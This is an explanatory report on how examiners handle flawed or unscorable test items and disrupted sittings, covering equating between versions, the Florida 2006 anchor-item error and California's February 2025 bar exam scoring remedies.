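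Rounding probably contributed to that rise. A candidate with 111 points was 0.065 points short of the exact standard. The college's written rule is to round to one decimal place, which would give 111.1 and fail that candidate, but its table uses whole numbers. RCEM also reports that removing an item has not harmed any candidate. That outcome is not guaranteed, because someone who had scored exactly 113, with all three deleted items correct, would have dropped to 110 and failed.

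### How many results flawed items change

Several studies have estimated how item flaws affect pass rates, with results that seem to conflict. In *The effects of violating standard item writing principles on tests and students*, Steven Downing compared the flawed and sound items of four medical-school exams. An expert panel had set a passing score for each item, so he could work out who would have passed on each group of items alone. The pass rate was 86% on the sound items and 77% on the flawed ones. His abstract gives 53% for the sound items and 47% for the flawed ones, but these are shares of all the passes added together, not pass rates.

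| Exam | Results | Passes on all items | Passes on sound items | Passes on flawed items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 199 | 191 | 187 | 178 |
| B | 179 | 171 | 169 | 165 |
| C | 177 | 133 | 151 | 89 |
| D | 194 | 142 | 139 | 142 |
| Total | 749 | 637 | 646 | 574 |

On 102 of the 749 results, the student passed the sound items but failed the flawed ones, and on 30 the student passed the flawed items but failed the sound ones. Downing concluded that flawed items alone had perhaps caused 10–15% of the students tested to fail wrongly, which would be 75 to 112 results. That estimate is probably too high, because it implies that most or even all of the 112 students who failed when all the items were scored together should have passed. Exam C accounts for most of the gap between sound and flawed items, and Downing warned that the two sets of items differed in length and reliability.

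Comparing results on all the items with results on only the sound ones is more useful to an examiner deciding whether to delete items. Deleting every flawed item would have added 18 passes on exam C and removed nine across the other three exams. The total would have risen by only nine, but at least 27 decisions would have changed.

Tarrant and Ware made this second comparison for ten nursing exams in Hong Kong in *The impact of item-writing flaws in multiple-choice questions on student achievement* (2008). Four reviewers found flaws in 47.3% of the items. On the full exams, 779 students (94.3%) passed, while 748 (90.6%) would have passed on the sound items alone. But 173 students scored 80% or higher on the sound items, compared with 120 on the full exams. Tarrant and Ware concluded that the flaws had not disadvantaged borderline students and had mainly penalised strong ones.

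The shorter test may explain part of this pattern. With about half the items gone, chance affects each percentage score more. On an exam that most people pass comfortably, this extra variation moves some students below the passing score and others above 80%, even if the deleted items were no worse than the rest. The same may have happened in three of Downing's exams.

The type of flaw probably matters too. Moore's *The Cognitive Cost of Poor Item Design* notes that flawed items were easier than sound ones in some studies and harder in others. It proposes that different flaws make different mental demands, and that their effects cancel out when researchers group the flaws together. For example, confusing negative wording makes an item harder, while a clue in the wording helps people who don't know the answer.

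The choice of passing score can exaggerate the effect of flawed questions on pass rates. When the testing firm Measurement Research Associates applied a passing score of 65% correct to real exam data, 37% of candidates passed on the flawed items, 71% on the sound items and 52% on the whole exam. But the firm chose 65% arbitrarily and used it for both groups of items. If the flawed items were harder, a panel would have set a lower passing score for them, and the gap would have been smaller.

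These studies mostly concern clumsy questions, such as those with "all of the above" as an option, which usually still have a right answer. Downing's instructors had removed 11 items from scoring before the analysis began, mainly for ambiguity or other content problems. The studies therefore provide little evidence of how many decisions change when a question has a wrong or missing answer. The RCEM case is closer to that situation. It involved three of 180 items, and the pass rate rose by three percentage points.

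### Lost time and lost content

None of the four treatments gives candidates back the time they spent on a bad question. Suppose an exam allows 150 minutes for 100 items, and a candidate spends six minutes on an item that has no right answer. That is four and a half minutes more than the average, enough time for three other items. If the candidate would have had a 0.7 chance of answering each one correctly but now has to guess among five options, their expected score falls by about 1.5 points. Careful candidates may suffer most, because they notice that something is wrong and keep looking for the answer.

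The American Board of Ophthalmology (ABO, 2019) reported that almost 11% of doctors taking its online assessment for eye specialists failed to answer a question about cataract surgery within the 60 seconds allowed, compared with the usual 0 to 1%. Only 54% of those who did answer got it right, and some doctors complained that the text was too long. The board gave everyone the point. This made up for most of the harm, because each question had its own time limit and the doctors lost no time on the others. On an exam with a single time limit, the delay can affect every later answer.

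Examiners can reply that a general bonus would not fix this either, since it would also go to people who guessed in five seconds, and that candidates on most exams can skip a difficult question and return to it. These replies are fair when one item is faulty and most people finish early, but weaker when several items are faulty or time is tight. Computerised exams often record the time spent on each item, so examiners can check whether candidates who lingered on the bad question left more answers blank at the end. If many did, the later answers are unreliable too, and rescoring is not enough.

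Deleting many items at once, as happened with 29 questions on California's bar exam in 2025, also usually lowers reliability. On Downing's exam B, reliability fell from 0.66 with all 40 items to 0.50 with the 14 sound ones. On exams that report scaled scores, the conversion from raw scores may need to change as well.

Examiners can't tell from an exam's reliability which topics it has lost. Exam boards normally follow a blueprint, a plan that sets how many items each topic should have. If a medical exam has four items on drug doses and examiners delete three, a candidate can pass with almost no evidence that they can calculate a dose safely. Correcting the key or accepting a second answer keeps the topic in the exam. Crediting everyone keeps the planned number of points but loses the evidence, because a point that everyone receives doesn't distinguish candidates who know the material from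 those who don't. Before deleting a group of items, examiners need to check the remaining items against the blueprint. If almost none cover an essential topic, they will have to test it again with new questions.

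## Redoing the equating between test versions

Deleting or crediting an item changes how hard a test version is, so the table that converts its raw scores to scaled scores no longer fits exactly. Examiners can keep the old table or calculate a new one. A new table can change every candidate's scaled score, including those of candidates who left the flawed item blank.

### How equating works

Kolen (1988), in *Traditional Equating Methodology*, imagines a 40-item test that uses a different version each year, with an average score of 27 one year and 30 in another. Raw scores alone can't show whether the second group was stronger, the second version was easier, or both. Giving every group the same average scaled score doesn't help either, because a candidate would then score higher by taking the test with a weaker group.

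One solution is to divide a large group of candidates at random and give each half a different version. The halves should be about equally able, so a gap between their averages reflects the difficulty of the versions. Linear equating then matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the average of their own version:

y = μY + (σY/σX)(x − μX)

Here x is a raw score on version X, y is the equivalent score on version Y, and μ and σ are a version's average and standard deviation. If X has an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and Y has 62 and 12, then a score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above average, so it corresponds to 62 + 12, or 74, on Y.

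Equipercentile equating instead matches scores by percentile rank. If 60% of the group scores below 63 on X, the equivalent score on Y is the one that 60% of the group scores below. This method can handle, for example, a version that is harder only for weak candidates, but it usually needs more data.

Many testing organisations can't give two versions on the same day, often for security reasons, so they compare different groups through anchor items, which both groups answer. In Kolen's example, group A averages 72 out of 100 on the first version and group B averages 77 on the second. On 20 anchor items, group A gets 65% right and group B gets 75%. This suggests that group B would score about 10 points higher than group A on the same test. Its average is only 5 points higher, so the second version is probably about 5 points harder. Kolen warns that this reasoning is greatly simplified and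 that a full analysis might even reach the opposite conclusion. No statistical method fully corrects for differences between the groups.

### How deleting an item changes the conversion

Suppose random halves of a group take versions X and Y, with averages of 60 and 62 and equal spreads. The formula reduces to y = x + 2, so a passing score of 65 on Y corresponds to 63 on X. The examiners then discover that one item on X has no right answer and delete it. Half of the people who took X had earned the point for it, so the average on X falls to 59.5. If the spread hardly changes, the new conversion is y = x + 2.5 and the equivalent passing score on X is 62.5.

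Candidates who missed the item keep their raw score and gain half a point on the Y scale. Those who got credit for it lose that point but regain half of it through the conversion, so they end up half a point lower. A candidate who had a raw score of 63 with credit for the item now fails, because the new raw score of 62 converts to 64.5.

The size of the shift depends on the share of candidates, p, who got the item right. Those who missed it gain p points and the others lose 1 − p, so the average stays the same. If 90% got the item right, those who missed it gain 0.9 points and everyone else loses 0.1.

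The Massachusetts Tests for Educator Licensure (MTEL), which teachers take to qualify in that state, use the linear formula to carry a passing score to a new version. MTEL's *Formula for Equating* includes only the scorable items of each version, so deleting an item changes the average in the formula and produces a new passing score. Examiners who adjust the passing score this way should not also subtract the Angoff estimate for the deleted item, or they will correct for the same deletion twice.

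Dorans (1983), in *Effects on Score Distribution of Deleting an Unkeyable Item From a Test*, analyses the problem formally and illustrates it with SAT data. Dorans uses "deletion" to mean changing the key so that either every response to the item counts as correct, even a blank, or none does. In the formal model, the effect on scores depends on the properties of the item and the test, each person's response, and the rounding rules. Dorans also examines how the choice between the two treatments interacts with the decision to redo the equating.

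| Treatment of the item | Change for those who had the point | Change for those who missed it | Average change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delete, keep old conversion | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Delete, calculate new conversion | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Credit everyone, keep old conversion | 0 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Credit everyone, calculate new conversion | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |

With a new conversion, the two treatments give identical results, as they do when examiners adjust an Angoff passing score. Crediting everyone lowers nobody's score only if the old conversion is kept, and the group's scores are then half a point too high compared with those of people who took version Y. Similar gaps can arise between the old and new versions of an AI benchmark.

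Rounding can again affect who passes. The candidate who scored 63 with credit for the item fails with 64.5 on the Y scale, but would pass if the examiners rounded reported scores to the nearest whole number, with halves going up.

Rescoring a test can change the results only slightly. After deleting the rolling-circle question from the 1982 SAT, the College Board rescored the mathematics sections of 300,000 students and told 3,000 colleges to expect new results within 10 days. Officials told Education Week that most scores would stay the same, and the Associated Press reported that the others could go down as well as up.

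The SAT reports scores in steps of 10, so a shift of a fraction of a raw point changes the reported score only if it crosses a rounding boundary. A new conversion would produce the increases for students who had missed the question, but the increases don't prove that the College Board calculated one. The SAT at that time took off a quarter of a point for a wrong answer, and deleting the question cancelled that penalty, which could have been enough to raise some scores by a step.

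### When the flawed item is an anchor

A wrong key on an ordinary item directly affects only the people whose answers are scored wrongly, but one on an anchor item can affect everyone, because analysts use the anchors to estimate the whole group's ability.

Suppose an exam has 100 scored items and 20 separate anchor items that don't count toward the result. Normally 70% of candidates get one of the anchor items right, but this year someone enters the wrong key for it and only 10% match. The group's average on the anchors falls by 0.6 out of 20, or three percentage points. Following Kolen's simplified reasoning, the analysts would judge this year's candidates to be three points weaker, and the new version three points easier, than they really are. They would then set the raw passing score three points too high, even though the program had marked every scored answer correctly.

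The mistake also passes into later versions. In another of Kolen's examples, a raw score of 28 on version 1 converts to a scaled score of 14. Analysts find version 2 one point easier than version 1, and version 3 one point easier than version 2. A 30 on version 3 therefore equals a 29 on version 2 and a 28 on version 1, and converts to 14. If the first comparison was wrong and versions 1 and 2 were equally hard, a candidate with 30 on version 3 should have received 15, the scaled score for 29 on version 1. The 14 is wrong even though the comparison between versions 2 and 3 was correct.

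To repair such an error, analysts have to recalculate the first faulty conversion and every later one that depends on it. Kolen recommends linking each new version to two earlier ones as a check. If the two links give different results, at least one of them has a problem.

The obvious repair is to drop the flawed anchor and redo the equating with the others, but the remaining anchors must still represent the whole test. Kolen describes two groups that are equally good overall. Group A gets 70% of one type of item right and 80% of a second type, while group B does the reverse. If three-quarters of the anchors are of the first type, group A averages 72.5% on them and group B averages 77.5%. The analysts would infer a five-point difference in ability that doesn't exist. Dropping several anchors on one topic can create this imbalance.

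*Sensitivity of IRT Equating to the Behavior of Test Equating Items* compared the results of keeping and discarding anchor items whose difficulty had changed unusually from one year to the next. The data came from four statewide testing programmes, with samples of 7,128 to 17,737 high school students. Discarding these items affected the average gain between years more than it affected individual scores. It may therefore matter more to a school judged on its yearly progress than to most of its students, although even a small change can matter to a student near the passing score.

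### The Florida reading test

Nobody could repair a problem with the anchor questions in the 2006 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test, which the state gave to schoolchildren. The share of third graders who were proficient in reading rose from 67% to 75% that year, whereas in previous years it had risen by one to three percentage points. When it fell back to 69% in 2007, state officials began to look for a mistake. Cech (2007), in *Florida Scoring Glitch Sparks Broad Debate*, reported that the officials found anchor questions near the front of the 2006 test that had previously been at the back, where children are more tired.

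The state commissioned the Buros Center for Testing at the University of Nebraska to investigate. In *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3*, Geisinger, Foley and colleagues (2007) found that the anchors had moved forward by an average of 19.4 places in 2006, compared with 4.6 in 2007. The further forward an item moved, the more children tended to answer it correctly (the correlation was −0.58). Their better performance on the anchors made the children look like better readers than they were, so the equating raised their scores on the rest of the test.

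Cech reported that the state was regrading about 204,000 exams, but that plan failed. According to the Florida Department of Education's *Notice of Emergency Rule* (2007), officials learned on 31 May that no valid statistical method could correct the scores. Geisinger and colleagues strongly advised against rescoring. They explain that no suitable formula exists for adjusting answers to a change in an item's position, and that the department and its contractors had repeatedly looked for another way to equate the test. Dropping a single item would not have solved the problem, because the anchors had moved as a group.

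The inflated scores could also have distorted the next year's school grades. Florida graded schools partly on how much each child had improved, and a 2006 score that was too high would make a child's progress by 2007 look too small. The emergency rule therefore left the 2006 third-grade reading scores out of the 2007 school grades, unless including them showed a larger gain. This kept the error from lowering a school's grade but did not correct any child's score.

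### When the conversion itself was wrong

A faulty conversion is often easier to repair because the raw scores are still good. The organisation can correct the conversion table and apply it again. In 1999 the testing company CTB/McGraw-Hill had to make a similar repair after mistakes in converting raw scores to national percentile rankings, rather than in equating two versions.

*Error Affects Test Results In Six States* (Viadero, 1999) traced the fault to 3% of the data from a national comparison group of 150,000 students. Many low scorers were ranked too low and some high scorers too high, while rankings in the middle were not expected to change. New York City used low rankings to decide which pupils had to attend summer school. *Test Company Apologizes For N.Y.C. Summer School Mixup* (White, 1999) reported that the city had wrongly assigned 8,668 children, and that 3,492 of them then had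 to repeat a grade. The small error did so much harm because it shifted rankings near the cutoff.

In another case, the College Board corrected 15,500 results on the SAT II subject tests in 1998, 14,900 in mathematics and 600 in Japanese. *College Board Rescores 15,500 Tests* (Sandham, 1998) described a mistake in equating the tests with those of previous years. The Los Angeles Times' *Grading Errors on SAT Tests May Cost Some College Hopefuls* was more specific, reporting that wrong answers had counted as zero instead of minus a quarter of a point. The correction lowered the average score by about 15 to 20 points, but some low scorers lost as much as 100, presumably because they had given more wrong answers.

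The difference between the two accounts affects the repair. Analysts can leave the raw scores alone if only the conversion table is wrong, but they must correct any faulty raw scores before recalculating the table, or it will be wrong too. Allalouf puts item analysis and final raw scores before equating for this reason. Analysts who find a bad item late have to repeat all the steps that follow.

### When the reference group was disrupted

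A disrupted sitting can also distort the results of later exams. Suppose that random halves of a group take versions X and Y, and that construction noise lowers scores in the X rooms by an average of four points. Analysts who don't know about the noise will conclude that X is four points harder than it is and set its passing score four points too low. This roughly compensates the disrupted candidates on average, but it gives too much to those who sat far from the noise and too little to those who sat near it. Undisturbed candidates who take X a year later, or a new version equated to X, all get a four-point advantage.

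Anchor items keep analysts from mistaking the effects of a disruption for a difficult test version only if the disruption affects the anchors as much as the other items. If the software freezes in the last half hour and all the anchors came earlier, the disrupted group will look as able as usual on the anchors, and the analysts will attribute its low total scores to the difficulty of the version.

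Geisinger and colleagues simulated a related problem, in which proficiency rose by four percentage points among the students whose answers the state used for equating but by only two points among everyone else. The equating then tended to overestimate scores across the state. Only about 5% of Florida's students took the anchor items, so a disturbance in a few schools could in principle have affected results everywhere.

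The usual repair would be to recalculate the conversion without the disrupted candidates and apply it to everyone. If the remaining groups differ too much in ability, Allalouf suggests using background information, such as earlier test scores, to form a matched group. The new conversion protects later candidates, but the disrupted candidates' answers still reflect the noise, so those candidates need another remedy.

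### When a new equating is worth the disturbance

A new conversion matters most when people compare results across versions, or when the passing score comes from another version. It matters much less when a college awards 50 places to the 50 best candidates on a single version. Once the examiners have settled the raw scores, a linear conversion changes the candidates' scaled scores but not their order.

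Because a new conversion also lowers some people's scores, examiners may want a hold-harmless rule, under which no one's score goes down. In the example with versions X and Y, half the group would then gain half a point and the rest would keep their scores. The average would rise by a quarter of a point, and scores on X would again be slightly too high compared with those on Y. Examiners may accept this to spare the candidate who had 63, but they can't also claim that the two versions are exactly equivalent.

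Sampling error is the other cost. Every equating rests on a limited number of candidates, and another group would have produced a slightly different conversion. For linear equating with two random groups of n people each, the standard error near the average score is about

σ × √(2/n)

With a standard deviation of 10, the standard error is 1.4 points for groups of 100 and 0.5 points for groups of 800. An organisation that recruits two new groups to correct a half-point error therefore needs about 800 people in each for the typical sampling error to be as small as the correction. With smaller groups, the correction may well make the scores worse.

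The number of people who supply the equating data matters more than the number who take the test. In their main simulation of the Florida test, Geisinger and colleagues assumed 180,000 students, but only 2,700 for each set of anchor items. Across 100 runs with a true rise of two percentage points in the share of proficient students, the estimated rise had a standard deviation of 4.3 points. The share appeared to fall in 28 runs and to rise by more than eight points in 11. Chance might therefore explain part of Florida's jump, although the investigators considered the moved anchors by far the most likely cause. The rise in 2006 was about five to seven points larger than usual, so a new equating with a similar sample could have had an error nearly as large as the one it was meant to fix.

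Recalculating from the original responses after a deletion adds far less uncertainty. The sampling error in the old conversion remains, but in the simple case the adjustment depends only on the share of candidates who answered the deleted item correctly. If that share is 0.5 in a group of 100, its standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05 points, a tenth of the correction. Even a small testing programme can make this adjustment if it kept the original responses.

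## Lowering the passing score and estimating missing answers

When a disruption makes candidates' scores too low, examiners can lower the passing score for everyone or estimate the answers that candidates were unable to give. California did both after its February 2025 bar exam, which people must pass to practise law there. In the end, 65.3% of candidates passed, compared with an estimated 36% who would have passed without any adjustment.

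### What went wrong

On the first day of the exam, candidates write five essays and take a performance test, a practical legal task based on supplied facts and legal sources. On the second day, they answer 200 multiple-choice questions. The State Bar of California, which licenses the state's lawyers, used to buy these questions from the National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), which does not let candidates take its test remotely. To save money, the State Bar commissioned its own questions and hired Meazure Learning to run the exam online and at test centres.

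Of the 4,231 people who took part, 3,886 sat the full exam. The rest sat a one-day written version for lawyers already licensed elsewhere. Nearly two-thirds tested remotely. According to the State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Proposed Raw Passing Score* (2025), the software froze, disconnected people and displayed their typing late. Some candidates never received the file and library for the performance test. Proctors gave wrong information and interrupted people as they worked.

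In a State Bar survey answered by 66% of all candidates, 96% of respondents reported at least one technical problem during the written part and 86% during the multiple-choice part. Candidates with problems had more reason to reply, but even if none of the non-respondents had any, about 63% of all candidates had a technical problem during the written part.

The California State Auditor's *The February 2025 Bar Exam* (2026) found that participants in a November 2024 trial exam had reported similar crashes and freezes. Meazure Learning blamed the participants' computers. The State Bar told candidates to use more powerful computers but did not run its own test of the company's servers.

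In March the State Bar offered a new exam to people who could not open the software, had submitted fewer than four of the six written answers, or had answered too few multiple-choice questions. The multiple-choice threshold was 175 of the 200 questions according to the State Bar's petition, but 100 according to the Auditor. Only 78 people took all or part of the March exam, so nearly everyone else depended on changes to the scoring.

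### The 29 unscored questions

The State Bar had always planned to leave 25 of the 200 questions unscored. The NCBE does the same, but it chooses its 25 in advance and uses them to try out questions for later exams. Most of California's questions were untried, so the State Bar's testing contractor, ACS Ventures, chose which 25 to leave unscored after seeing how candidates had answered.

ACS first removed 17 questions with negative discrimination. One of these had malfunctioned so badly that only about 4% of candidates answered it. ACS then removed eight more to reach the planned 175, with 25 in each of seven subjects. At that point the State Bar told ACS that its legal reviewer had doubted the accuracy of six questions before the exam, but too late to change them. ACS had already removed two of the six and now removed the other four, leaving 171.

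The reliability of the multiple-choice part rose from 0.87 to 0.89. Deleting many questions usually lowers reliability, but deleting ones that strong candidates tend to miss can raise it. The rise shows that the remaining questions ranked candidates more consistently, but not that their answer keys were legally correct.

Some of the deletions are debatable. With 3,886 candidates, chance typically moves a discrimination value near zero by about 1/√3,886, or 0.016. Three of the 17 values were only −0.01 or −0.02, so those questions may have been merely uninformative. One property-law question had a discrimination of −0.12, and 68% of candidates chose the same answer while only 8% chose the one marked correct. That pattern suggests a wrong key. If a lawyer had confirmed the error, correcting the key would have given the 68% a point that deletion gave to nobody.

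Three of the eight questions that ACS removed to reach 175 had discrimination values of 0.20 or more, above its target of 0.10. But the Auditor found that 19 of the 40 questions with statistical problems still counted towards scores, partly because the exam needed them to cover its subjects.

ACS had also written 29 of the 200 questions with ChatGPT, to fill gaps in the topics covered, and State Bar staff had not told the State Bar's leaders. The Auditor warned that having one contractor involved in writing, reviewing and scoring questions created the appearance of a conflict of interest. ACS showed no sign of favouring its own questions when deleting some. It removed six of its 29 (21%), compared with 17 of the 117 from the test-preparation company Kaplan (15%) and six of the 54 from the State Bar's exam for first-year law students (11%).

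### How the passing score fell

The new questions had no link to earlier exams, so the State Bar had to decide how many raw points should correspond to the usual scaled passing score of 1390. It asked a panel of lawyers and law teachers how many questions a minimally competent new lawyer should answer correctly, a judgment similar to the one in the Angoff method. The panel said 129 of 171. Chad Buckendahl, the psychometrician at ACS, recommended 120. The Committee of Bar Examiners, which oversees the exam, chose 114.

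| Proposal | Multiple choice (of 171) | Written (of 700) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Panels' judgments | 129 | 518 | 647 |
| Buckendahl's main recommendation | 120 | 440 | 560 |
| Buckendahl's lower alternative | 117 | 430 | 547 |
| Committee's choice | 114 | 420 | 534 |

Candidates had to pass only on their total score, so a strong written score could make up for a weak multiple-choice score. Only 1.8% of candidates would have met the panel's standard for the written part. Buckendahl instead chose a written passing score that would produce roughly the same pass rate as the multiple-choice part.

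The reduction from 129 to 120 was two standard errors of the mean. This statistic estimates how much the average judgment would vary if the State Bar repeated the exercise with other, similar panels:

standard error of the mean = standard deviation of the judges' totals / √(number of judges)

Two standard errors came to nine points, so each was 4.5, as it would be for a panel of nine judges whose totals had a standard deviation of 13.5. The calculation can justify treating any passing score between about 120 and 138 as compatible with the panel's view, but it doesn't justify choosing the bottom of the range. Buckendahl based that choice on past pass rates. If the candidates were as able as those of the previous two Februaries, a score of 122 would reproduce the usual multiple-choice pass rate for first-time takers (45%), and 120 would do so for repeat takers (29%).

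To prevent false fails, California's committee further lowered the passing score from 120 to 114, a reduction of two standard errors of measurement, which the State Bar put at three points each. The standard error measures chance variation in one candidate's score. On the State Bar's figures, a candidate whose long-run average is exactly 120 would score below 120 about half the time, but below 114 only about 2% of the time. The drawback is that someone with a long-run average of 114 now passes about half the time. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine adjusts in the opposite direction on some of its exams, adding one standard error to the passing score to prevent false passes.

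The standard error is probably larger than three points. Candidates averaged about 112 on the scored questions. With a reliability of 0.89, a standard error of three implies a standard deviation of about nine points (3/√0.11), so only about 20% of candidates would reach 120. Buckendahl expected about a third to reach it, which implies a standard deviation of about 18 and a standard error of about six. If so, the committee subtracted only one standard error, and a candidate with a long-run average of 120 would still score below 114 about one time in six.

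In either case, the standard error of measurement cannot show how many points anyone lost because of the software, since chance affects scores even when an exam runs smoothly. The size of the reduction was a policy choice. A staff report in the appendix to a later petition called it "a deliberate policy adjustment" (State Bar of California, 2025). The committee's resolution, in the same appendix, describes the earlier cut from 129 to 120 as two standard errors of measurement as well. The two cuts cannot have used the same statistic, since two standard errors equal nine points in the earlier cut and six in the later one.

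The committee approved the total of 534 by ten votes to one, and the California Supreme Court accepted it on 2 May 2025. State Bar staff estimated that this was equivalent to lowering the scaled passing score from 1390 to about 1310. The reduction applied only to this exam. The State Bar had intended to equate future exams to this one, but dropped the plan so that neither the disruption nor the lower standard would affect later candidates.

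### Estimating the missing answers

A blank answer normally earns no points. For candidates with blanks, Buckendahl estimated the missing answers using the Rasch model, which calculates the chance of a correct response from the difference between a candidate's ability and a question's difficulty. Researchers have also used this model to screen AI benchmarks for flawed items.

The analyst first uses all the candidates' answers to estimate the difficulty of each question. The analyst then finds the ability at which the model predicts the number of correct answers a particular candidate gave, and puts that ability and the difficulty of each blank question into the formula. For a candidate with an ability of 1 who left three questions blank, with difficulties of 0, 1 and 2, the probabilities of a correct answer are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so the three blanks are worth about 1.5 points in total.

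Imputation can substantially raise the score of a candidate who left many questions blank. Suppose a candidate answered 150 of the 171 questions and got 105 of those right, or 70%. If the 21 blank questions were about as hard as the others, the model would add about 14.7 points, for a score of about 120.

Written answers can earn many different scores, so Buckendahl used an extension of the Rasch model called the partial credit model. It gives a probability for each possible score, and the candidate receives the most likely one. In the State Bar's example, a candidate has a 10% chance of scoring 40, a 30% chance of 50, a 40% chance of 60 and a 20% chance of 70. The imputed score is 60, although the average weighted by probability is 57. With other probabilities, the method could give a score below the average.

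Candidates qualified if they had answered about two-thirds of a part, meaning at least 114 of the 171 scored questions or four of the six written tasks. (The multiple-choice share of the passing score was also 114, by coincidence.) With fewer answers, the estimate of ability would have been less certain and more of the final score would have depended on it.

Multiple-choice imputation was available to 382 people, and one other person had answered too few questions to qualify. Of the 382, 205 had one blank, 125 had two to four, and 52 had five or more. Another 45 people were missing written answers: 33 were missing one and 12 were missing two. The State Bar also imputed performance-test scores for 18 people who had written something but had no access to the file and library. Multiple-choice imputation could add at most four points for the 330 people with one to four blanks, so the lower passing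 score must account for most of the additional passes.

Buckendahl acknowledged that nobody knew why an answer was blank, so a candidate who had skipped a question received the same estimate as one whose screen had frozen. He considered this a minor limitation, which is reasonable when most of the people concerned had only one blank. A more serious problem is that the model estimates a candidate's normal ability from the answers they did give. If the software kept freezing throughout the exam, that estimate will be too low, and so will the imputed scores.

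Some candidates also complained that imputation penalised people who had hurried to enter something. For example, two candidates who would each normally get 70% of questions right might both lose the time they needed for ten four-option questions. The one who left them blank would receive about seven points, while the one who followed the usual advice to guess could expect 2.5. Similarly, a few hurried sentences of an essay earned a low mark, while an empty page could earn an imputed one.

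Examiners could reduce this unfairness by treating very fast answers as missing, since the State Bar had data on how long people spent on each question. They would still have to guess whether a disruption had made someone rush.

### Why California did not adjust scores individually

California had used a more targeted remedy in July 2021, when exam software turned some candidates' screens black or blue and forced them to restart their computers. The State Bar calculated each written question's relative difficulty from the scores of candidates who had no technical trouble. In its example, those candidates averaged 78 across all questions but 76 on the first, so the first question was two points harder than average.

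Suppose an affected candidate averaged 70 on the questions without technical trouble. The expected score on the first question would be 68. If graders had given the answer 60, the State Bar would raise it to 68, but if they had given it 72, the candidate would keep the 72. This hold-harmless rule applied only to affected questions. It was slightly generous because it also raised scores that were below expectation by chance. The NCBE made a similar adjustment to the multiple-choice scores.

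The 2021 method requires examiners to know who was affected and on which questions, and to have a large undisturbed group for comparison. In 2025 almost every survey respondent reported problems, which ranged from a missing highlighter to repeated crashes. Buckendahl looked at complaints, survey answers, essay lengths, calls to technical support and time spent on each question. These sources were not always consistent about the same candidate. He concluded that the data were not reliable enough to sort candidates by how severely they were disrupted.

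The State Bar did later try to identify candidates who had experienced no disruption. In an email to applicants, it described repeating one of its imputations with a narrow and a broad definition of this group (State Bar of California, 2025). However, although a few misclassified people barely change the average of a large group, the same mistake in an individual adjustment could deny someone a licence.

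Examiners might still have treated the clearest cases separately. The Auditor reports that about 400 survey respondents said they could not open the file and library for the performance test, but the State Bar initially imputed scores for only 18 people for that reason. Some of the 400 may have gained access later. Checking the 400 respondents' computer records would have been much easier than ranking all 4,231 candidates by how badly the exam had gone for them.

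### Further adjustments after the results

The State Bar of California's *State Bar Announces February 2025 Bar Exam Results* (2025) gave a pass rate of 55.9% on the full exam, the highest for a spring exam since 1965. That rate reflects a bonus, unrelated to the disruption, for 527 people who had done well enough in the November trial. Without the bonus, about 54.5% would have passed.

After candidates saw their scores, many told the State Bar's trustees that the remedies were inadequate. The committee met again on 30 May and adopted two more changes by six votes to two. Normally, when candidates narrowly fail on the first reading of their written answers, a second set of graders reads all six answers and the State Bar averages the two scores for each. Under one of the changes, the State Bar would use the higher score instead, which allowed 227 more people to pass.

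State Bar staff had warned that using the higher of two readings would bias scores upwards. If each grader's score for an essay typically misses the candidate's true level by five points in either direction, the higher of two readings exceeds their average by about 5/√π, or 2.8 points. Over five essays that adds about 14 points, even for a candidate who had no software problems. The change helped candidates who were near the passing score, whether or not a disruption had lowered their scores.

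The other change addressed the performance test. For everyone who had still not passed, the State Bar used the partial credit model and the results of people who had passed to predict a performance-test score from the pattern of the candidate's essay scores. It used the prediction only when this was higher than the actual score. The Supreme Court approved the change on 11 June, and 80 more people passed. The State Bar also repeated the analysis with supposedly undisturbed candidates as the comparison group. Fewer people would have passed that way, and none who hadn't already passed.

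The Auditor's figures cover everyone who took either version of the exam:

| Stage | Additional passes | Pass rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before adjustments (Buckendahl's estimate) | – | about 36% |
| Lower passing score and imputation of missing answers | about 930 | about 58% |
| Higher of two readings | 227 | about 63.4% |
| Imputation of performance-test scores | 80 | 65.3% |

By the end of May, the State Bar had also found 13 people who had failed because of clerical errors in scoring. In eight cases, graders had not received all of the candidate's performance-test notes. The other five had taken the March exam, and staff had swapped their essay numbers or entered zero for an answer whose score they should have estimated. The State Bar then hired an outside organisation, HumRRO, to review the scoring of everyone who had failed.

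Other measures did not change the scores. The State Bar waived the fee for a later exam, up to July 2026, for nearly 3,000 people who had failed or withdrawn. About 1,000 of them had not used the waiver by March 2026. The State Bar of California's *Request That the Supreme Court Approve Additional Remedies* (2025) also sought permission for these candidates to practise temporarily under a licensed lawyer's supervision. Such a provisional licence limits the harm to a person who was wrongly failed without declaring that they passed.

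### Who gained from the lower passing score

A lower passing score gives everyone the same help, whatever happened to them. Suppose candidate A had no serious trouble and scored 540, candidate B lost 20 points to the software and scored 545 instead of 565, and candidate C lost 80 and scored 520 instead of 600. With a passing score of 560, all three fail. With 534, A and B pass and C still fails. The reduction corrects the result for B but gives A a false pass and leaves C, the worst affected, with a false fail.

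The committee's defence was that it could not tell A from B. Its chair, Alex Chan, pointed to the lack of uniform data about candidates' experiences, and the State Bar of California (2025) reported that the committee considered one adjustment for everyone the fairest solution. Without an adjustment, B would have failed because of faults for which the State Bar was responsible. But this argument does not settle how large the reduction should be, and it does not help C.

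The written scores do not suggest that the whole group lost many points. Candidates on the full exam averaged 423 of 700 points on the first reading, compared with 411 in 2023 and 408 in 2024. Only the performance test had a lower average than in both earlier years, at 58 out of 100 instead of 60. That fits the complaints that candidates could not copy text from the file and library into their answers. But the essay questions change every year, so easier questions could have hidden a loss. A minority of candidates, like candidate C, could also have been severely harmed even though the average was good.

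Buckendahl's recommended passing score of 120 already allowed for the average effect of the disruption, because he chose it to reproduce the pass rates of earlier years. If software faults had lowered everyone's score by four points, the passing score that reproduced those rates would also have been four points lower. The committee then subtracted another six points for the same disruption. This extra reduction can make sense as a way to help people who lost more than the average, but it also passes many who lost less.

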